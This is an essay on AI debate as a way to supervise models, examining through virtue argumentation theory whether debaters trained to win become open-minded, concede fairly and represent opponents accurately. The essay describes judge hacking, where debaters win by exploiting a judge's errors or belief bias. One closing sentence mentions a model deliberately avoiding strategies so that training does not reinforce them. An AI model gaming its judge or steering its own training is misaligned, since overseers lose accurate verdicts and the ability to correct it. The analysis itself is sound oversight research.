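# Argumentative Virtues in AI Debaters Trained to Win

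## AI debate and the virtues of a good arguer

AI debate is a method for supervising AI systems on questions that the supervisor could not answer alone. Two models argue before a judge, which may be a person or another model, usually a weaker one. Developers can train the debaters using the judge's verdict as the reward, and they hope that the verdicts will tend to be correct. In virtue argumentation theory, a branch of the philosophy of argument that is about twenty years old, philosophers ask what makes someone a good arguer. Their answers include open-mindedness, willingness to concede and fairness in stating an opponent's views. A reward for winning does not directly measure these traits, so training on it might strengthen them, weaken them or leave them unchanged.

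### The debate game

Irving, Christiano and Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed debate in *AI safety via debate* (2018) to address a limit of the ordinary way of training a model to human preferences, in which people rate what the model did. Rating works when people can recognise good behaviour. Few people could program a robot to do a backflip, for example, but most can tell a good one from a bad one. Rating fails when an answer contains a flaw too subtle for the rater to find. A second model could point out the flaw, but the rater may be unable to tell whether the alleged flaw is real. The exchange therefore has to continue as a debate, in which the first model replies to the criticism, the second answers the reply, and so on.

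In the basic game, both debaters see a question and each states an answer (the two answers may be the same). They then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit, and the judge reads the exchange and picks a winner. Irving and colleagues suggest telling the judge that the winner is whoever "said the most useful true thing". They illustrate the game with a question about where to go on vacation. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The exchange continues until one debater can think of nothing more that would change the judge's mind, and resigns.

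A debate follows one path through a very large tree of possible arguments, rather than listing all the considerations for and against each destination. That path is evidence about the whole tree only if both debaters choose their strongest replies, much as one game between two strong Go players is evidence about which opening was better. Irving and colleagues draw an analogy with complexity theory. If H is a check simple enough for the judge to carry out, a single model arguing lets the judge settle whether some statement x passes H. Adding an opponent lets the judge settle whether there is an x that passes H whatever reply y the opponent makes, and every further round adds another layer of this kind. Given perfect play and polynomially many rounds in the size of the question, a judge limited to polynomial time could decide any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with polynomial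 memory and unlimited time. Irving and colleagues don't expect real models to achieve this, and the practical hope rests on the empirical claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

Irving and colleagues say that under this design, debaters who switch arguments admit defeat, so if Alice dropped Alaska and proposed Hawaii after hearing Bob's case for Bali, Bob should win. They grant that this is unnatural in a human discussion, where both sides learn as they go, but they are interested in the end point of training, when each debater already has the best argument available and has nothing left to learn from the other. They do want judges to reward the modesty of admitting ignorance, provided that the debater can also argue successfully that ignorance is justified. Without that condition, a debater could answer every question by declaring it too hard.

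The debate game is zero-sum. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) gives the first debater an expected payoff of p, the probability that the judge accepts that debater's side, and the second an expected payoff of 1 − p. The two always sum to one, so one debater's gain is the other's loss. The payoffs depend only on the verdict, so a fair restatement or a candid admission changes a debater's expected payoff only by changing p.

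In the 2018 proposal, the debaters choose what to argue for. Irving and colleagues contrast this with courtrooms and competitive debating, where someone must defend the weaker side, and they did not want to train any model explicitly to deceive. Experimenters often assign sides anyway, to test whether the debater with the right answer beats a determined liar. Irving and colleagues did so in a small experiment on images of handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of each image. One debater argued for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one, and they took turns choosing which pixels to reveal. With six random pixels, the classifier named the right digit 59.4% of the time. When the debaters chose the pixels and the liar had to name its false digit in advance, the honest debater won 88.9% of the games. When the liar did not have to name a digit, and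 any wrong guess by the judge counted as its win, the honest debater won 74.4%.

Designers have good reason to hold debaters to what they first said, because a liar who can keep adjusting the story is harder to catch. But the same rule keeps an honest debater from correcting a mistake. Assigning debaters a position also makes their character harder to study. A debater told to defend a wrong answer cannot concede without failing at its task, so its refusal to concede may reflect its instructions more than any trait.

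Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one model, with no opponent, argues to the judge for an answer that may be right or wrong. If judges do no better after a debate than after a consultancy, the opponent has not helped them.

### Training debaters, and how training can go wrong

In reinforcement learning, developers score a model's outputs and adjust the model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. They don't have to show the model how to earn the score. In debate, the score comes from the verdict. The opponent can be a copy of the same model, an arrangement called self-play, so each side faces a harder opponent as training goes on. Because people's time is expensive, Irving and colleagues suggested training another model to predict human verdicts and letting it judge most of the debates.

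Training of this kind differs from having finished models debate. A researcher can instruct two finished models to argue opposite sides and study the transcripts without changing either model. Such a study can show how models behave when told to win, but not how thousands of rewarded victories would change them. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), the researchers did train the debaters, and as the title indicates, they wanted to make the judge more accurate.

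A model under reinforcement learning learns whatever raises its score, including ways of exploiting the scorer's mistakes. In debate this is called judge hacking, which means winning the judge's approval by exploiting its errors instead of being right. The digit experiment offers a small example, although its debaters found their moves by search, not training. Lies succeeded most easily when a debater passed off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9. Irving and colleagues suspect this was because debaters could reveal only bright pixels, so an honest debater could not show the judge a dark spot where an 8 would have been bright. Human judges have weaknesses too, including belief bias, the tendency to rate an argument by whether its conclusion already seems true. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), the company's plain-language announcement, lists among the method's limits that people may believe whatever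 they want to believe. A debater could learn to win by arguing for what the judge wants to believe.

### From good arguments to good arguers

Logicians traditionally assess whether an argument's premises are true and whether its conclusion follows. Cohen (2005), in *Arguments that Backfire*, pointed out that some arguers make their conclusions less credible by arguing for them, even though a bad argument for a claim should logically leave the claim no worse off. Explaining this requires looking at the arguer and the setting as well as the inference. Aberdein read a theory of virtue into Cohen's work in a 2006 conference paper, *Virtue Argumentation*, before Cohen had openly adopted one. Aberdein (2010) stated the theory more fully in *Virtue in argument*.

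The idea has older roots in ethics. Aristotle described each virtue as the right degree of some quality, between a vice of excess and a vice of deficiency. Courage, for example, lies between rashness and cowardice. Moral philosophers revived the study of virtue in the twentieth century, and epistemologists (philosophers of knowledge) followed, but they disagreed about what an intellectual virtue is. Ernest Sosa counted any reliable faculty, such as good eyesight or memory. Linda Zagzebski used the term for acquired excellences of character. Aberdein borrowed heavily from her list, which includes open-mindedness in gathering evidence and fairness in evaluating other people's arguments.

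Applying virtue theory to argument has met two objections. The first is that judging a case by the person making it looks like the ad hominem fallacy. Aberdein replies that it is legitimate to bring up an arguer's bias, conflict of interest or deceit, because these are faults in arguing, but not faults that have no bearing on it. The second, set out by McKeon (2024) in *On the Virtue-Theoretic Approach*, is that an argument's cogency does not depend on whether anyone argued virtuously for it. A valid proof is still valid when a bully presents it. Gascón, in *Virtue and arguers*, avoids both objections by studying only the traits that make people excel at arguing and leaving the evaluation of arguments aside. That version suits AI debate best, because the judge already evaluates the arguments and training changes the arguer.

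In *Virtue, in Context*, Cohen (2013) asks separately what makes an arguer, an argument and argumentation as a whole praiseworthy. The designers of AI debate need the argumentation as a whole to go well, meaning that the judge ends up with the right answer. Two unscrupulous debaters might achieve that by exposing each other's tricks, even though neither has the virtues of a good arguer.

The aims of the two fields are still close. In Aberdein's account, a virtuous knower tends to acquire true beliefs, while a virtuous arguer tends to spread them. A valid proof fails by this measure if it is too long or confusing to convince its audience. Aberdein also separates virtue from skill, using a test that the philosopher Philippa Foot found in Aristotle and Aquinas. A deliberate mistake counts less against a person's skill than an accidental one, but more against their virtue. Sliding between two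 senses of a word without noticing shows a lack of skill, while doing it on purpose and getting away with it shows both skill and vice. In *Virtue Theories of Argument*, a recent overview of the field, Aberdein and Cohen (2024) draw a similar contrast across repeated arguments. A person with a "killer instinct" may win every argument and still leave nobody willing to argue with them again, which makes them an effective arguer but not a good one. A debater in training doesn't face this consequence, because its opponents can't decline the next round.

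In *Courageous Arguments and Deep Disagreements*, Aberdein takes willingness to imply a reflectively aware choice. It is unclear whether models make such choices, and so whether they can have virtues in this sense. But the paper also offers a broader reading, on which a disposition to modify one's position is enough, whether or not it reflects an act of will. Aberdein proposed this reading for people whose rigidity comes from upbringing and bad luck, and it applies equally well to AI debaters. On that reading, an argumentative virtue is a stable disposition, and evidence of one is a pattern that holds across many debates, including those where the virtuous move makes winning less likely.

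### Cohen's ideal arguer and its failed neighbours

Cohen's ideal arguer is willing to engage in serious argument, to listen to others, to modify a position and to question the obvious. Cohen describes this figure largely by contrast with types of arguers who go wrong. He places willingness to listen between the Deaf Dogmatist, who ignores relevant objections and questions, and the Concessionaire, who undermines a good case by conceding points that nobody had earned. Aberdein worked out the other pairings from Cohen's descriptions. Willingness to question lies between the Eager Believer, who accepts claims without scrutiny, and the Unassuring Assurer, who argues for things the audience would have granted anyway and so makes them sound doubtful. Willingness to engage lies between the Argument Provocateur, who argues at all times, and the quietist, who won't argue at all. Cohen calls some of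 these arguers "tragic heroes" because each takes something admirable too far.

Not all of these failings carry over to AI debate. The protocol requires both debaters to speak, so neither can be a quietist. A critic rewarded for disputing whatever the other side offers has been assigned the role of Argument Provocateur, so its quarrelsomeness is weak evidence of its character. Eager belief is a greater danger in the judge than in the debaters. A reward for winning is most likely to affect where a debater falls between the Deaf Dogmatist and the Concessionaire, and open-mindedness, willingness to concede and fair representation are all closely related to that position.

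### Three virtues in a transcript

An invented exchange can show what to look for. The question is whether n³ − n is divisible by 6 for every whole number n, which it is. The proposer, the debater who offers an answer, says yes and factors the expression into (n − 1)n(n + 1), a product of three consecutive whole numbers. At least one of the three is even and one is a multiple of 3, so the product is divisible by 2 and by 3. The proposer concludes that it is divisible by 6, on the general rule that a number divisible by two numbers is divisible by their product. The critic, the debater who argues against the answer, repeats the rule accurately and objects that 12 is divisible by 4 and by 6 but not by 24. The proposer checks the example, grants that the rule is false as stated, and restricts it to divisors that share no factor greater than 1, such as 2 and 3. The critic agrees that this repair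 works and withdraws the objection.

**Open-mindedness** is readiness to take an opposing view seriously and to let good reasons change one's own. Kwong (2015), in *Open-Mindedness as a Critical Virtue*, quotes and criticises Cohen's definition, which ranges from listening carefully to adopting the other view, or dropping one's own, where that is called for. Cohen concluded that people whose beliefs are mostly true have little to gain from an open mind and something to lose. Kwong replies that when someone hears out an objection and then abandons a true belief, the cause is careless reasoning or poor memory rather than open-mindedness, which is equally compatible with keeping the belief, even with greater confidence than before. For Kwong, open-mindedness requires only a willingness to take a novel viewpoint seriously.

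This narrower core is useful for reading transcripts because it separates open-mindedness from conceding. The proposer in the example was open-minded throughout while still maintaining that 6 divides n³ − n. We can tell because the reply depends on the objection. The proposer works through 12, 4, 6 and 24 and asks whether the proof relies on a case like that. A closed-minded reply, such as that the result is well known and the critic is quibbling, would have been the same whatever the critic had said. An excessively open-minded debater would reopen a settled step every time someone voiced a doubt. If the critic asks for the third time, without giving a reason, whether one of three consecutive numbers must really be even, the proposer may decline to go over it again. Kwong cites Jason Baehr, another philosopher of open-mindedness, who holds that being open-minded is a virtue only where one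 can reasonably think it may help in reaching the truth.

**Willingness to concede** is readiness to grant a point, or the whole question, when the reasons require it. In a transcript, the concession should be explicit, name the point it gives up and follow a reason that justifies it. The proposer should also stick to it, and not return to the broken rule two turns later. The critic's withdrawal at the end is also a concession, and a critic rewarded for defeating the proposer would give up more by it than the proposer does by conceding. The Deaf Dogmatist repeats the rule more firmly or changes the subject. The Concessionaire, shown the number 12, withdraws the true claim that 6 always divides n³ − n, which would look humble but leave the judge with a false belief about the theorem.

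A debater that grants a trivial point in order to seem reasonable is harder to classify. A single transcript may not be enough to distinguish this from a sincere concession, and the cases to look for are those in which the point at issue decides the debate. Concessions also conflict somewhat with the 2018 rules. Irving and colleagues illustrate a losing switch with a change of answer, from Alaska to Hawaii, but their wording of the rule also covers changes of argument. A strict judge could count the proposer's repair as a defeat, even though the answer was right all along and the proof is now better.

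**Fair representation** means stating an opponent's position and reasons accurately before answering them. The familiar failure is the straw man, a distorted version of an opponent's argument that the speaker attacks in place of the real one. Aikin and Casey (2014), in *Don't Feed The Trolls*, describe three forms, and the critic in the example could have committed any of them:

- In the representational form the speaker distorts the view. The critic reports the proposer as claiming that the product of *any* three whole numbers is divisible by 6, and refutes this with 1 × 5 × 7 = 35. The word "consecutive" has gone missing.
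- The weak man involves no distortion. Say the proposer had also given a second, sound proof, by checking each possible remainder of n on division by 6. The critic demolishes the faulty rule and announces that the theorem has no proof.
- The hollow man belongs to nobody. The critic remarks that some people think a few examples prove a theorem, and knocks that down.

Aikin and Casey don't think that distortion is always wrong. A music teacher who tells a student that the playing sounds like a tortured cat is exaggerating for a good reason. Distortion is a fault when it is used to close the discussion early and make the opponent look unfit for it. The weak man deserves special attention in AI debate because Irving and colleagues want a debater to need to expose a flaw in only one of the opponent's arguments, however many the opponent gave. Short debates depend on this rule. They suggest having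 debaters state their confidence in each point, so that a weak point is open to attack only if the debater who made it was overconfident. Even so, a critic who follows the protocol correctly may argue in a way that a virtue theorist would criticize.

A reader cannot spot a straw man from the offending turn alone. Stevens (2021) explains in *Fooling the Victim* that the speaker's own words may contain no fallacy, and that the problem shows only when they are compared with a more accurate understanding of the original argument. Aikin and Casey (2017) likewise say in *Straw man* that detection requires knowing the correct representation. In a debate transcript, the judge can find the original a few lines up but still has to understand it, and it is doubtful that the judge can do so in the cases for which people want AI debate.

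Fairness can also go too far. Aikin and Casey (2016), in *Straw Men, Iron Men, and Argumentative Virtue*, call it iron-manning when a speaker reconstructs someone's argument as stronger than it was. This is often admirable, because a view is best tested against its strongest opponent. They argue that it becomes a fallacy when the improved argument is still unlikely to be relevant or to succeed, when improving it takes time from clearer issues, when it encourages more bad arguments from the same speaker, or when it makes earlier critics look as if they had attacked a straw man. They use the difference between good and bad iron-manning to mark the limits of open-mindedness. In the example, an overgenerous critic would add the condition about common factors when restating the general rule, and the judge would never learn that the proposer had got it wrong. The proposer can also iron-man its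 own argument. When the critic raises the number 12, the proposer can reply that it had obviously meant divisors with no common factor, so that the critic seems to have misread a rule it quoted accurately.

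## Can someone who argues to win be a virtuous arguer?

Suppose the critic in the divisibility example sees how to repair the proposer's rule but keeps quiet about it. The critic has quoted the proposer accurately and raised a sound objection. But if the proposer never finds the repair, the judge may reject a true theorem. Philosophers of argument disagree about whether this silence is a fault. Their examples come from chess, courtrooms and household quarrels, and only some of their reasoning applies to AI debaters.

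### Missed opportunities

*Missed Opportunities In Argument Evaluation* (Cohen, 2014) pointed out an asymmetry in how people criticise arguments. Critics fault an arguer who overlooks an obvious objection, and textbooks teach students to look for this mistake. Overlooking an obvious reason in one's own favour also leaves an argument weaker than it could have been, but nobody expects the other side to mention it, and no standard list of fallacies includes it.

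Cohen tells a story about a chess final in which an older grandmaster, who has narrowly missed the championship several times, sees the young defending champion about to make a badly flawed move. He whispers to her that she has a much stronger move and that playing it will make a better game. He is admirable, but Cohen doubts that he is a great chess player, since his love of the game interfered with his skill at it. If a philosopher strengthened an opponent's case in the same way, we would be reluctant to call that philosopher a worse arguer.

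Cohen mostly blames arguers' silence about reasons the other side has missed on the "dominant adversarial model", which treats argument as a kind of war. In a war, helping the other side is treason. He also thinks the silence is partly justified, because arguers have different roles. Proponents have to find their own reasons, and opponents have no duty to do it for them. Judges may notice what a proponent missed, but they are supposed to stay out of the argument, so nobody is left to point it out. Cohen looks for a way around this by separating neutrality from non-interference. A coach who stops a practice match to give advice interferes while remaining neutral, and a fan in the stands takes sides without interfering. Only a referee has to avoid both taking sides and interfering. The best candidate for pointing out missed reasons is the kibitzer, an onlooker who gives unwanted advice to everyone.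 AI debate in its basic form has a referee but nobody in this role.

Cohen describes an opponent's help as supererogatory, meaning good to give but not wrong to withhold, but then says argumentation theorists should resist this idea because it would commit them to two scales. One would rate traits by whether they make someone a better arguer and the other by whether they make the argument better, so a trait could score well on one and badly on the other. This happens in chess, where the final measure of skill is winning games. Cohen thinks arguers can avoid it because we don't have to measure success in arguing by the number of wins.

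The reward forces a debater in training to argue to win, so its position is closer to a chess grandmaster's than to a philosopher's. A critic that offered a repair for the argument it was criticizing would help the judge reach the right answer but lower its own score.

### Is cooperation a duty or a default?

Bailin and Battersby, in *DAMed If You Do; DAMed If You Don't*, think Cohen created his own puzzle by continuing to talk about proponents and opponents. They compare arguing to a children's game in which the players work together to overcome an obstacle. Letting these players help each other seems puzzling only if we call them opponents. They would replace roles with tasks, such as offering reasons, finding objections and revising positions. Any participant can take on any task, and the inquiry is defective if a task goes undone, whoever was supposed to do it.

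Bailin and Battersby base their case on the purpose of argumentation, which they think is to reach reasoned judgments. They borrow a distinction from von Radziewsky (2013), in *The virtuous arguer*, between this general purpose and an arguer's own goal in a particular argument. Someone who wants the best-supported answer has a reason to weigh opposing views fairly and to concede to stronger reasons, so these virtues are part of the practice. Losing can even be the better outcome, because the loser may have replaced a false belief with a true one while the winner learned nothing.

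Bailin and Battersby also reject the idea that disagreement makes people adversaries. Trudy Govier argued in 1999 that all argument is at least minimally adversarial, because arguing for a claim means arguing against anyone who doesn't accept it. They reply that one can oppose a claim without opposing the person who holds it. Govier later found flaws in her original defence, as she explains in *Reflections on Minimal Adversariality* (2021).

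Bailin and Battersby accept that some arguments have official winners, but they distinguish courts from formal debates. Lawyers try to win, but a trial as a whole aims at a just decision by a judge or jury. The main goal in a formal debate is to win, and Bailin and Battersby expect little gain in knowledge from it because the format forces a choice between two positions and doesn't let anyone combine the best of each. Everything in an AI debate is supposed to serve the judge's decision, as in a trial. But the judge has to pick a winner even if each debater is partly right, as in a formal debate.

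Stevens and Cohen (2018), in *The Attraction of the Ideal has no Traction on the Real*, grant for the sake of argument that argumentation aims to improve what people believe, but deny that a virtuous arguer must therefore cooperate at every step. They treat cooperation as a default that circumstances can override. They define an adversarial stance as arguing with the goal of winning, and a cooperative stance as making as many relevant contributions as possible without preferring any outcome. In one example, a couple argue about who should walk the dog on a cold, wet night, and one of them remembers that the other chased a raccoon away from the garbage the night before. A fully cooperative arguer would mention this, lose the argument and walk the dog.

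Stevens and Cohen give three reasons why a virtuous arguer might take the adversarial stance, but they may not all apply to AI debate.

The cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber argue that human reasoning evolved mainly for persuading others and evaluating what they say. People easily find reasons for what they already believe, but they are better at spotting flaws in someone else's argument. Argument between people who disagree can therefore correct the biases of both, but Mercier and Sperber say the arguers must share an interest in the truth and be willing to admit defeat. The reward gives two AI debaters no such shared interest when their payoffs always sum to one. Only the judge is supposed to want the truth, so the correction works only if the judge can tell that an argument has failed without the loser admitting it.

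In a trial, everyone relies on each lawyer to argue one side. Stevens and Cohen imagine a defence lawyer who concludes that her client is guilty and gives the prosecutor incriminating arguments. She breaks a promise to her client and also disrupts a procedure that depends on her defending him. The objection about procedure applies well to AI debate. If one debater presents both sides while the other presents only its own, the judge hears far more for one answer than for the other, for reasons unrelated to the evidence.

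A partisan can take advantage of someone who insists on cooperating. Stevens and Cohen recommend responding to adversarial behaviour in proportion, which they compare to tit-for-tat, the strategy of copying the other player's last move in a repeated game. Self-play training makes both debaters equally partisan, so each one's partisanship can be defended as a response to the other's, but that defence isn't available to the developer who rewarded them both.

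For Stevens and Cohen, whether an adversarial stance is virtuous depends on the arguer's motive. A virtuous arguer tries to win because doing so in that setting will improve what everyone ends up believing, and she stops when it no longer does. A selfish arguer may make the same moves. In *Angelic Devil's Advocates and the Forms of Adversariality* (2020), Stevens and Cohen admit that their 2018 paper made Bailin and Battersby look more hostile to adversarial argument than they are. Bailin and Battersby accept, for instance, a group member playing devil's advocate to stop the others from agreeing too quickly.

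### Different roles, different virtues

Stevens (2016; earlier version published under the name von Radziewsky) begins *The Virtuous Arguer* by observing that what looks like a virtue in one argument may look like a vice in another. Stevens proposes that an arguer has to master two sets of virtues, and with them four roles that sometimes differ greatly. The account contrasts an adversarial ideal of argument with a cooperative one. Adversarial argument works only if all the arguers know their reasons and can put them into words, and when one of them can't, the others should switch to helping. Stevens and Cohen say that open-mindedness is always important, but that a closed-minded judge does more damage than a closed-minded advocate.

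The devil's advocate combines an adversarial role with a cooperative aim. The title comes from the Catholic Church, where a lawyer argued against proposed saints to expose any defects in the case. Callard, in *The Devil’s Advocate’s Advocate*, defends the role as a safeguard within a group's deliberation. Stevens and Cohen's 2020 paper allows for this role by separating an adversarial attitude, which is wanting to win, from an adversarial stance, which is only playing an opposing role. The 2018 sense of "stance", which covers choosing moves in order to win, fits AI debate better because the reward measures winning.

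Stevens and Cohen call their ideal the angelic devil's advocate and compare her to a sparring partner, whose punches may feel the same as a rival's but who is there to help. They think such people are very rare. Someone who agrees to defend a position for the sake of argument tends to start identifying with it, and then worries about looking foolish if it fails. Someone who doesn't care at all makes only a token effort, which can be worse than no opposition, because the other person comes away thinking their argument has survived a test. Terzian and Corbalán (2024), in *Diabolical devil's advocates and the weaponization of illocutionary force*, discuss the role's poor reputation outside philosophy, where speakers misuse it as cover.

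A model might be better suited than a person to playing devil's advocate if it weren't rewarded for winning, because it needn't have held the view before the debate and has no colleagues to embarrass itself in front of. The reward gives it a substitute for the stake that corrupts human devil's advocates. An angelic devil's advocate also knows when to stop, but a critic trained to win gets no reward for telling the judge that it has run out of objections. Stevens and Cohen doubt that rules can make up for a missing cooperative attitude. Courts require lawyers to disclose evidence to each other, for example, but some comply by sending more paper than the other side can read.

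### What an assigned side excuses

Suppose an experimenter assigns the critic to argue that n³ − n is not always divisible by 6, and the proposer again relies on the faulty rule about divisors. The critic could repair the rule. Under Cohen's division of duties, it may withhold the repair, because finding it is the proposer's job.

The excuse depends on the proposer being able to give the judge the point that the critic left out. The proposer can't do this if it has no turns left, or if only the critic can see the relevant passage of a text. A consultant has no opponent, so it cannot appeal to a division of labour when it leaves out the best objection to its answer. Even adversarial legal systems limit silence in such cases. Prosecutors must disclose certain evidence, though they needn't suggest a winning strategy to the defence.

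Misquoting is different because no division of labour requires it. If the critic drops the word "consecutive" from the proposer's claim, it damages the material that the proposer and the judge need for their own tasks. Stevens (2019), in *The Roles We Make Others Take*, quotes three rules from the philosopher J. Anthony Blair that apply to arguers in general. Under these rules, it is wrong to use grounds one believes are false, to present an argument as legitimate when one believes it is fallacious, or to overstate how certain a claim is. A deliberate misquotation breaks the first rule. The rules can give way to something more important, and Stevens and Cohen are reluctant to condemn a person who uses fallacies to stop a friend from going back to an abusive partner. It is hard to think of a comparable emergency in a debate about divisibility, although Google DeepMind has defended letting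 its critic lie.

Refusal to concede falls between silence and misquotation because the assignment only partly excuses it. The critic may keep defending the answer "no", but should still grant particular points. A defence lawyer can admit that her client was at the scene and still defend him. The critic can likewise admit that 12 is not a counterexample to the repaired rule and look for another objection.

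Blair's rules allow a debater to offer true considerations in favour of a false answer, but these will usually not be enough to beat a competent opponent, so the debater will have to overstate something or lose. An honest advocate for a false answer should lose most of the time. If the training reward counts those losses as failures, whoever assigned the side is responsible for much of the resulting dishonesty.

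The limits of a role also depend on the procedure. Stevens and Cohen mention the American judge Richard Posner, who researched a drug on the internet because only one party to a case could afford an expert witness. Critics thought he had overstepped his role. In an inquisitorial system, where judges investigate the facts themselves, he would have been doing his job. Designers of AI debate can also change what a role includes, and could make pointing out a repair part of the critic's duties.

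### One argument or a lifetime of them

Aberdein and Cohen's arguer with a killer instinct wins each argument and runs out of people to argue with. The example works because human arguments are rarely isolated. Keeping quiet about the raccoon may save someone a walk in the rain tonight, but Stevens and Cohen note that it can hurt the relationship in the long run. They also cite Gascón's work on trust. Arguers who distrust each other question every premise and suspect the other side of hiding whatever would defeat its case. A person who expects to argue with the same people for years therefore has a selfish reason to be candid.

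A debater in training may go through more arguments than any person does in a lifetime, but it has no reason to protect its reputation if each debate is scored separately. A judge who remembers nothing from earlier debates cannot trust a debater less for misquoting someone the day before, and the debater's success over the whole of training is just its number of wins. Developers could show the judge each debater's record, so that a debater caught misquoting would be trusted less in later debates. But the judge still couldn't tell from a clean record whether the debater was fair or only careful not to get caught.

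### Reliable habits and good motives

In *Competitive debates and argumentative virtues*, Gascón distinguishes two kinds of virtue that debating might develop. Reliabilist virtues are close to skills and show in what the arguer produces, such as sound arguments and accurate objections. Responsibilist virtues, which include honesty and intellectual humility, depend on the arguer's motives. Gascón's account of these follows Zagzebski, who describes a virtue as "a deep quality of a person, closely identified with her selfhood."

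A debating handbook that Gascón cites advises competitors who want to win to interpret the other team's arguments in the strongest possible way and to avoid straw men. A competitor who follows this advice will represent opponents fairly, but may do so only in order to win. As Gascón says of rule-following in general, the same competitor might happily silence opponents if there were no penalty.

If virtue requires a good motive, and models have no motives, then a model cannot have argumentative virtues however well it behaves. That conclusion would settle little about AI debate, because Zagzebski thinks virtue requires more than a good motive. Gascon's *Arguing as a virtuous arguer would argue* quotes her as saying that it also requires reliable success in achieving what the motive aims at. On her account, a well-meaning debater who keeps misstating its opponent's position isn't fair. Virtue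 therefore requires reliable behaviour whether or not it also requires a good motive, and researchers can test for that behaviour without first deciding what goes on inside a model.

Designers can also test whether a debater stays fair when the judge cannot check, which is part of what a good motive was supposed to explain. A debater who is fair only because judges punish unfairness should stop being fair when, for instance, the judge has no access to the opponent's original words. If that happens, the fairness depended on the checking. Fairness that persists doesn't prove a good motive, since the debater may not have noticed that nobody was checking. But designers need it to persist, because they want to use debate on questions where the judge can check very little.

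Zagzebski's phrase about selfhood raises a further difficulty in self-play, where one model argues both sides. The model's character can't consist in loyalty to a conclusion that it also argues against. A disposition that belongs to the model rather than to its assigned role should appear on both sides. Researchers could test for this by comparing how accurately the model restates its opponent's arguments when it defends the true answer and when it defends the false one.

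By Foot's test, a deliberate mistake counts more against virtue, and less against skill, than an accidental one. Researchers can't easily tell whether a model made a mistake on purpose, but they can also ask it to summarize the proposer's argument outside a debate, where it has no side to defend. If the model keeps the word "consecutive" in the summary and drops it in the debate, it could restate the argument accurately, and the misquotation needs some other explanation. If it drops the word both times, it probably lacks the skill. The comparison is fair only if the text and its length are the same in both settings, since a long transcript could confuse a model with no tendency to distort anything.

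### Does a theory of good argument have to come first?

David Godden and Geoff Goddu are among the critics of virtue argumentation theory. Godden holds that virtues must be grounded in other kinds of value. On this view, we count fair representation as a virtue because it helps people see which reasons support which conclusions, so we must already know what a good reason is. Harvey Siegel raises a similar objection by asking a question that goes back to Plato's *Euthyphro*, whether arguments are good because virtuous arguers make them or virtuous arguers make them because they are good.

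Aberdein (2023), in *Virtues Suffice for Argument Evaluation*, accepts Godden's suggested definition that an argument is good if and only if a virtuous arguer, arguing virtuously, would use it. The word "would" avoids some obvious counterexamples. A bully's valid proof still counts as good because a virtuous arguer would use it too, while a virtuous person's occasional blunder does not. Aberdein complains that Godden then switches to asking whether a virtuous arguer actually used the argument, which makes the theory easier to attack.

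Aberdein bases his account of what a virtuous arguer would do on the moral philosopher Rosalind Hursthouse, who derives a rule from each virtue ("do what is honest") and a prohibition from each vice. Juli Thorson has drawn up such rules for argument, including one to seek truth as opposed to victory. An arguer who is adversarial for its own sake breaks that rule, while Stevens and Cohen's virtuous adversary can claim to follow it. Aberdein suggests that even modus ponens, the step from "if P then Q" and P to Q, might be a rule of this kind. This is the least convincing part of the reply, because the obvious reason to follow modus ponens has nothing to do with anyone's character: it never leads from truths to a falsehood.

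Aberdein also questions whether arguments in the abstract come before arguments between people, though his defence does not depend on this point. He cites Catarina Dutilh Novaes, who understands a mathematical proof as a dialogue between a prover and a sceptic in which the sceptic has become part of the proof. If the proof is correct, the sceptic only has to agree silently with each step. A critic facing a correct proof ought to do the same, but a critic rewarded for winning would lose every time it did.

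Gascón concedes more to the critics and claims only that virtuous arguers will usually produce good arguments, because reliably arguing well is part of being a virtuous arguer. McKeon defends the stronger view that an argument can be good because the arguer argued virtuously for it.

People who study AI debate can accept Godden's point and lose very little. In experiments they use questions whose answers they already know, so they have a standard of success that doesn't depend on virtue. They can test whether judges reach the right answer more often when the debaters concede and represent each other fairly. Cases are harder when nobody knows the answer and the judge cannot evaluate the arguments directly. In those cases, a debater's conduct on questions that people could check is some evidence about whether to believe it now, much as a witness's past honesty is. This evidence is reliable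 only to the extent that the debater's habits are stable.

### The speech, the model and the exchange

A single speech can contain a clear wrong, such as a misquotation, but any virtues or vices an AI debater has belong to the trained model. So researchers have to look for them in how the model argues on both sides of a question, and before both judges who can check what it says and judges who can't.

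The quality of an argument is a separate question from the virtue of the arguers. Cohen says in *Missed Opportunities* that virtuous arguers are necessary for a good argument but not sufficient. The designers of AI debate are betting that virtuous arguers aren't necessary either. If they are right, a correct verdict is weak evidence about the debaters' character. A wrong verdict is weak evidence too, since two fair debaters can both overlook the repair that would have saved the proof.

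## What a reward for winning pays for

Designers don't need virtuous debaters if the reward makes honesty the winning strategy. The 2018 proposal relies on this by claiming that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If the claim holds, Irving and colleagues hope that both debaters will tell the truth as convincingly as they can at every equilibrium, where neither could do better by changing strategy alone. Even then, a rule that rewards honest answers can penalize a debater for conceding.

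### When honesty wins

Irving and colleagues illustrate the claim with a debate about counting prime numbers. To take small numbers, suppose Alice says that there are 26 primes up to 100, when there are 25. The judge has time to test one number but not a hundred. Alice must also say how many primes lie in each half of the range. If she gives the true figure of 15 for the numbers up to 50, she has to claim 11 for the rest, where there are only 10. Bob only needs to know which half is wrong. He points to it, and Alice has to split it again, which requires a new lie. After about seven splits, she is making a false claim about a single number, which the judge can test.

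Lies in ordinary language can have the same problem. In another example from Irving and colleagues, two players describe a picture that the judge can't see. The honest player says that one spot is a cat's green eye. The liar, who claims the picture shows a dog, says the spot is a blade of grass, and the honest player replies that grass would also show green further up or down. Irving and colleagues report that the honest player tended to win when people at OpenAI played this game informally. The researchers usually limited how fast the judge could ask for information, to give the liar time to invent details.

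Several conditions must hold for honesty to be the best strategy. The debaters must be about equally strong, since a much stronger liar could tell lies that its opponent can't refute. Training must also stabilize. Irving and colleagues describe a possible cycle in which both debaters become honest and forget how to expose lies because they never meet any, so whichever one starts lying again wins. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) adds that a model might deliberately avoid some high-scoring strategies so that training doesn't reinforce them. The paper also requires honesty to be the best strategy for debaters with realistic computing power, which the prime example doesn't establish.

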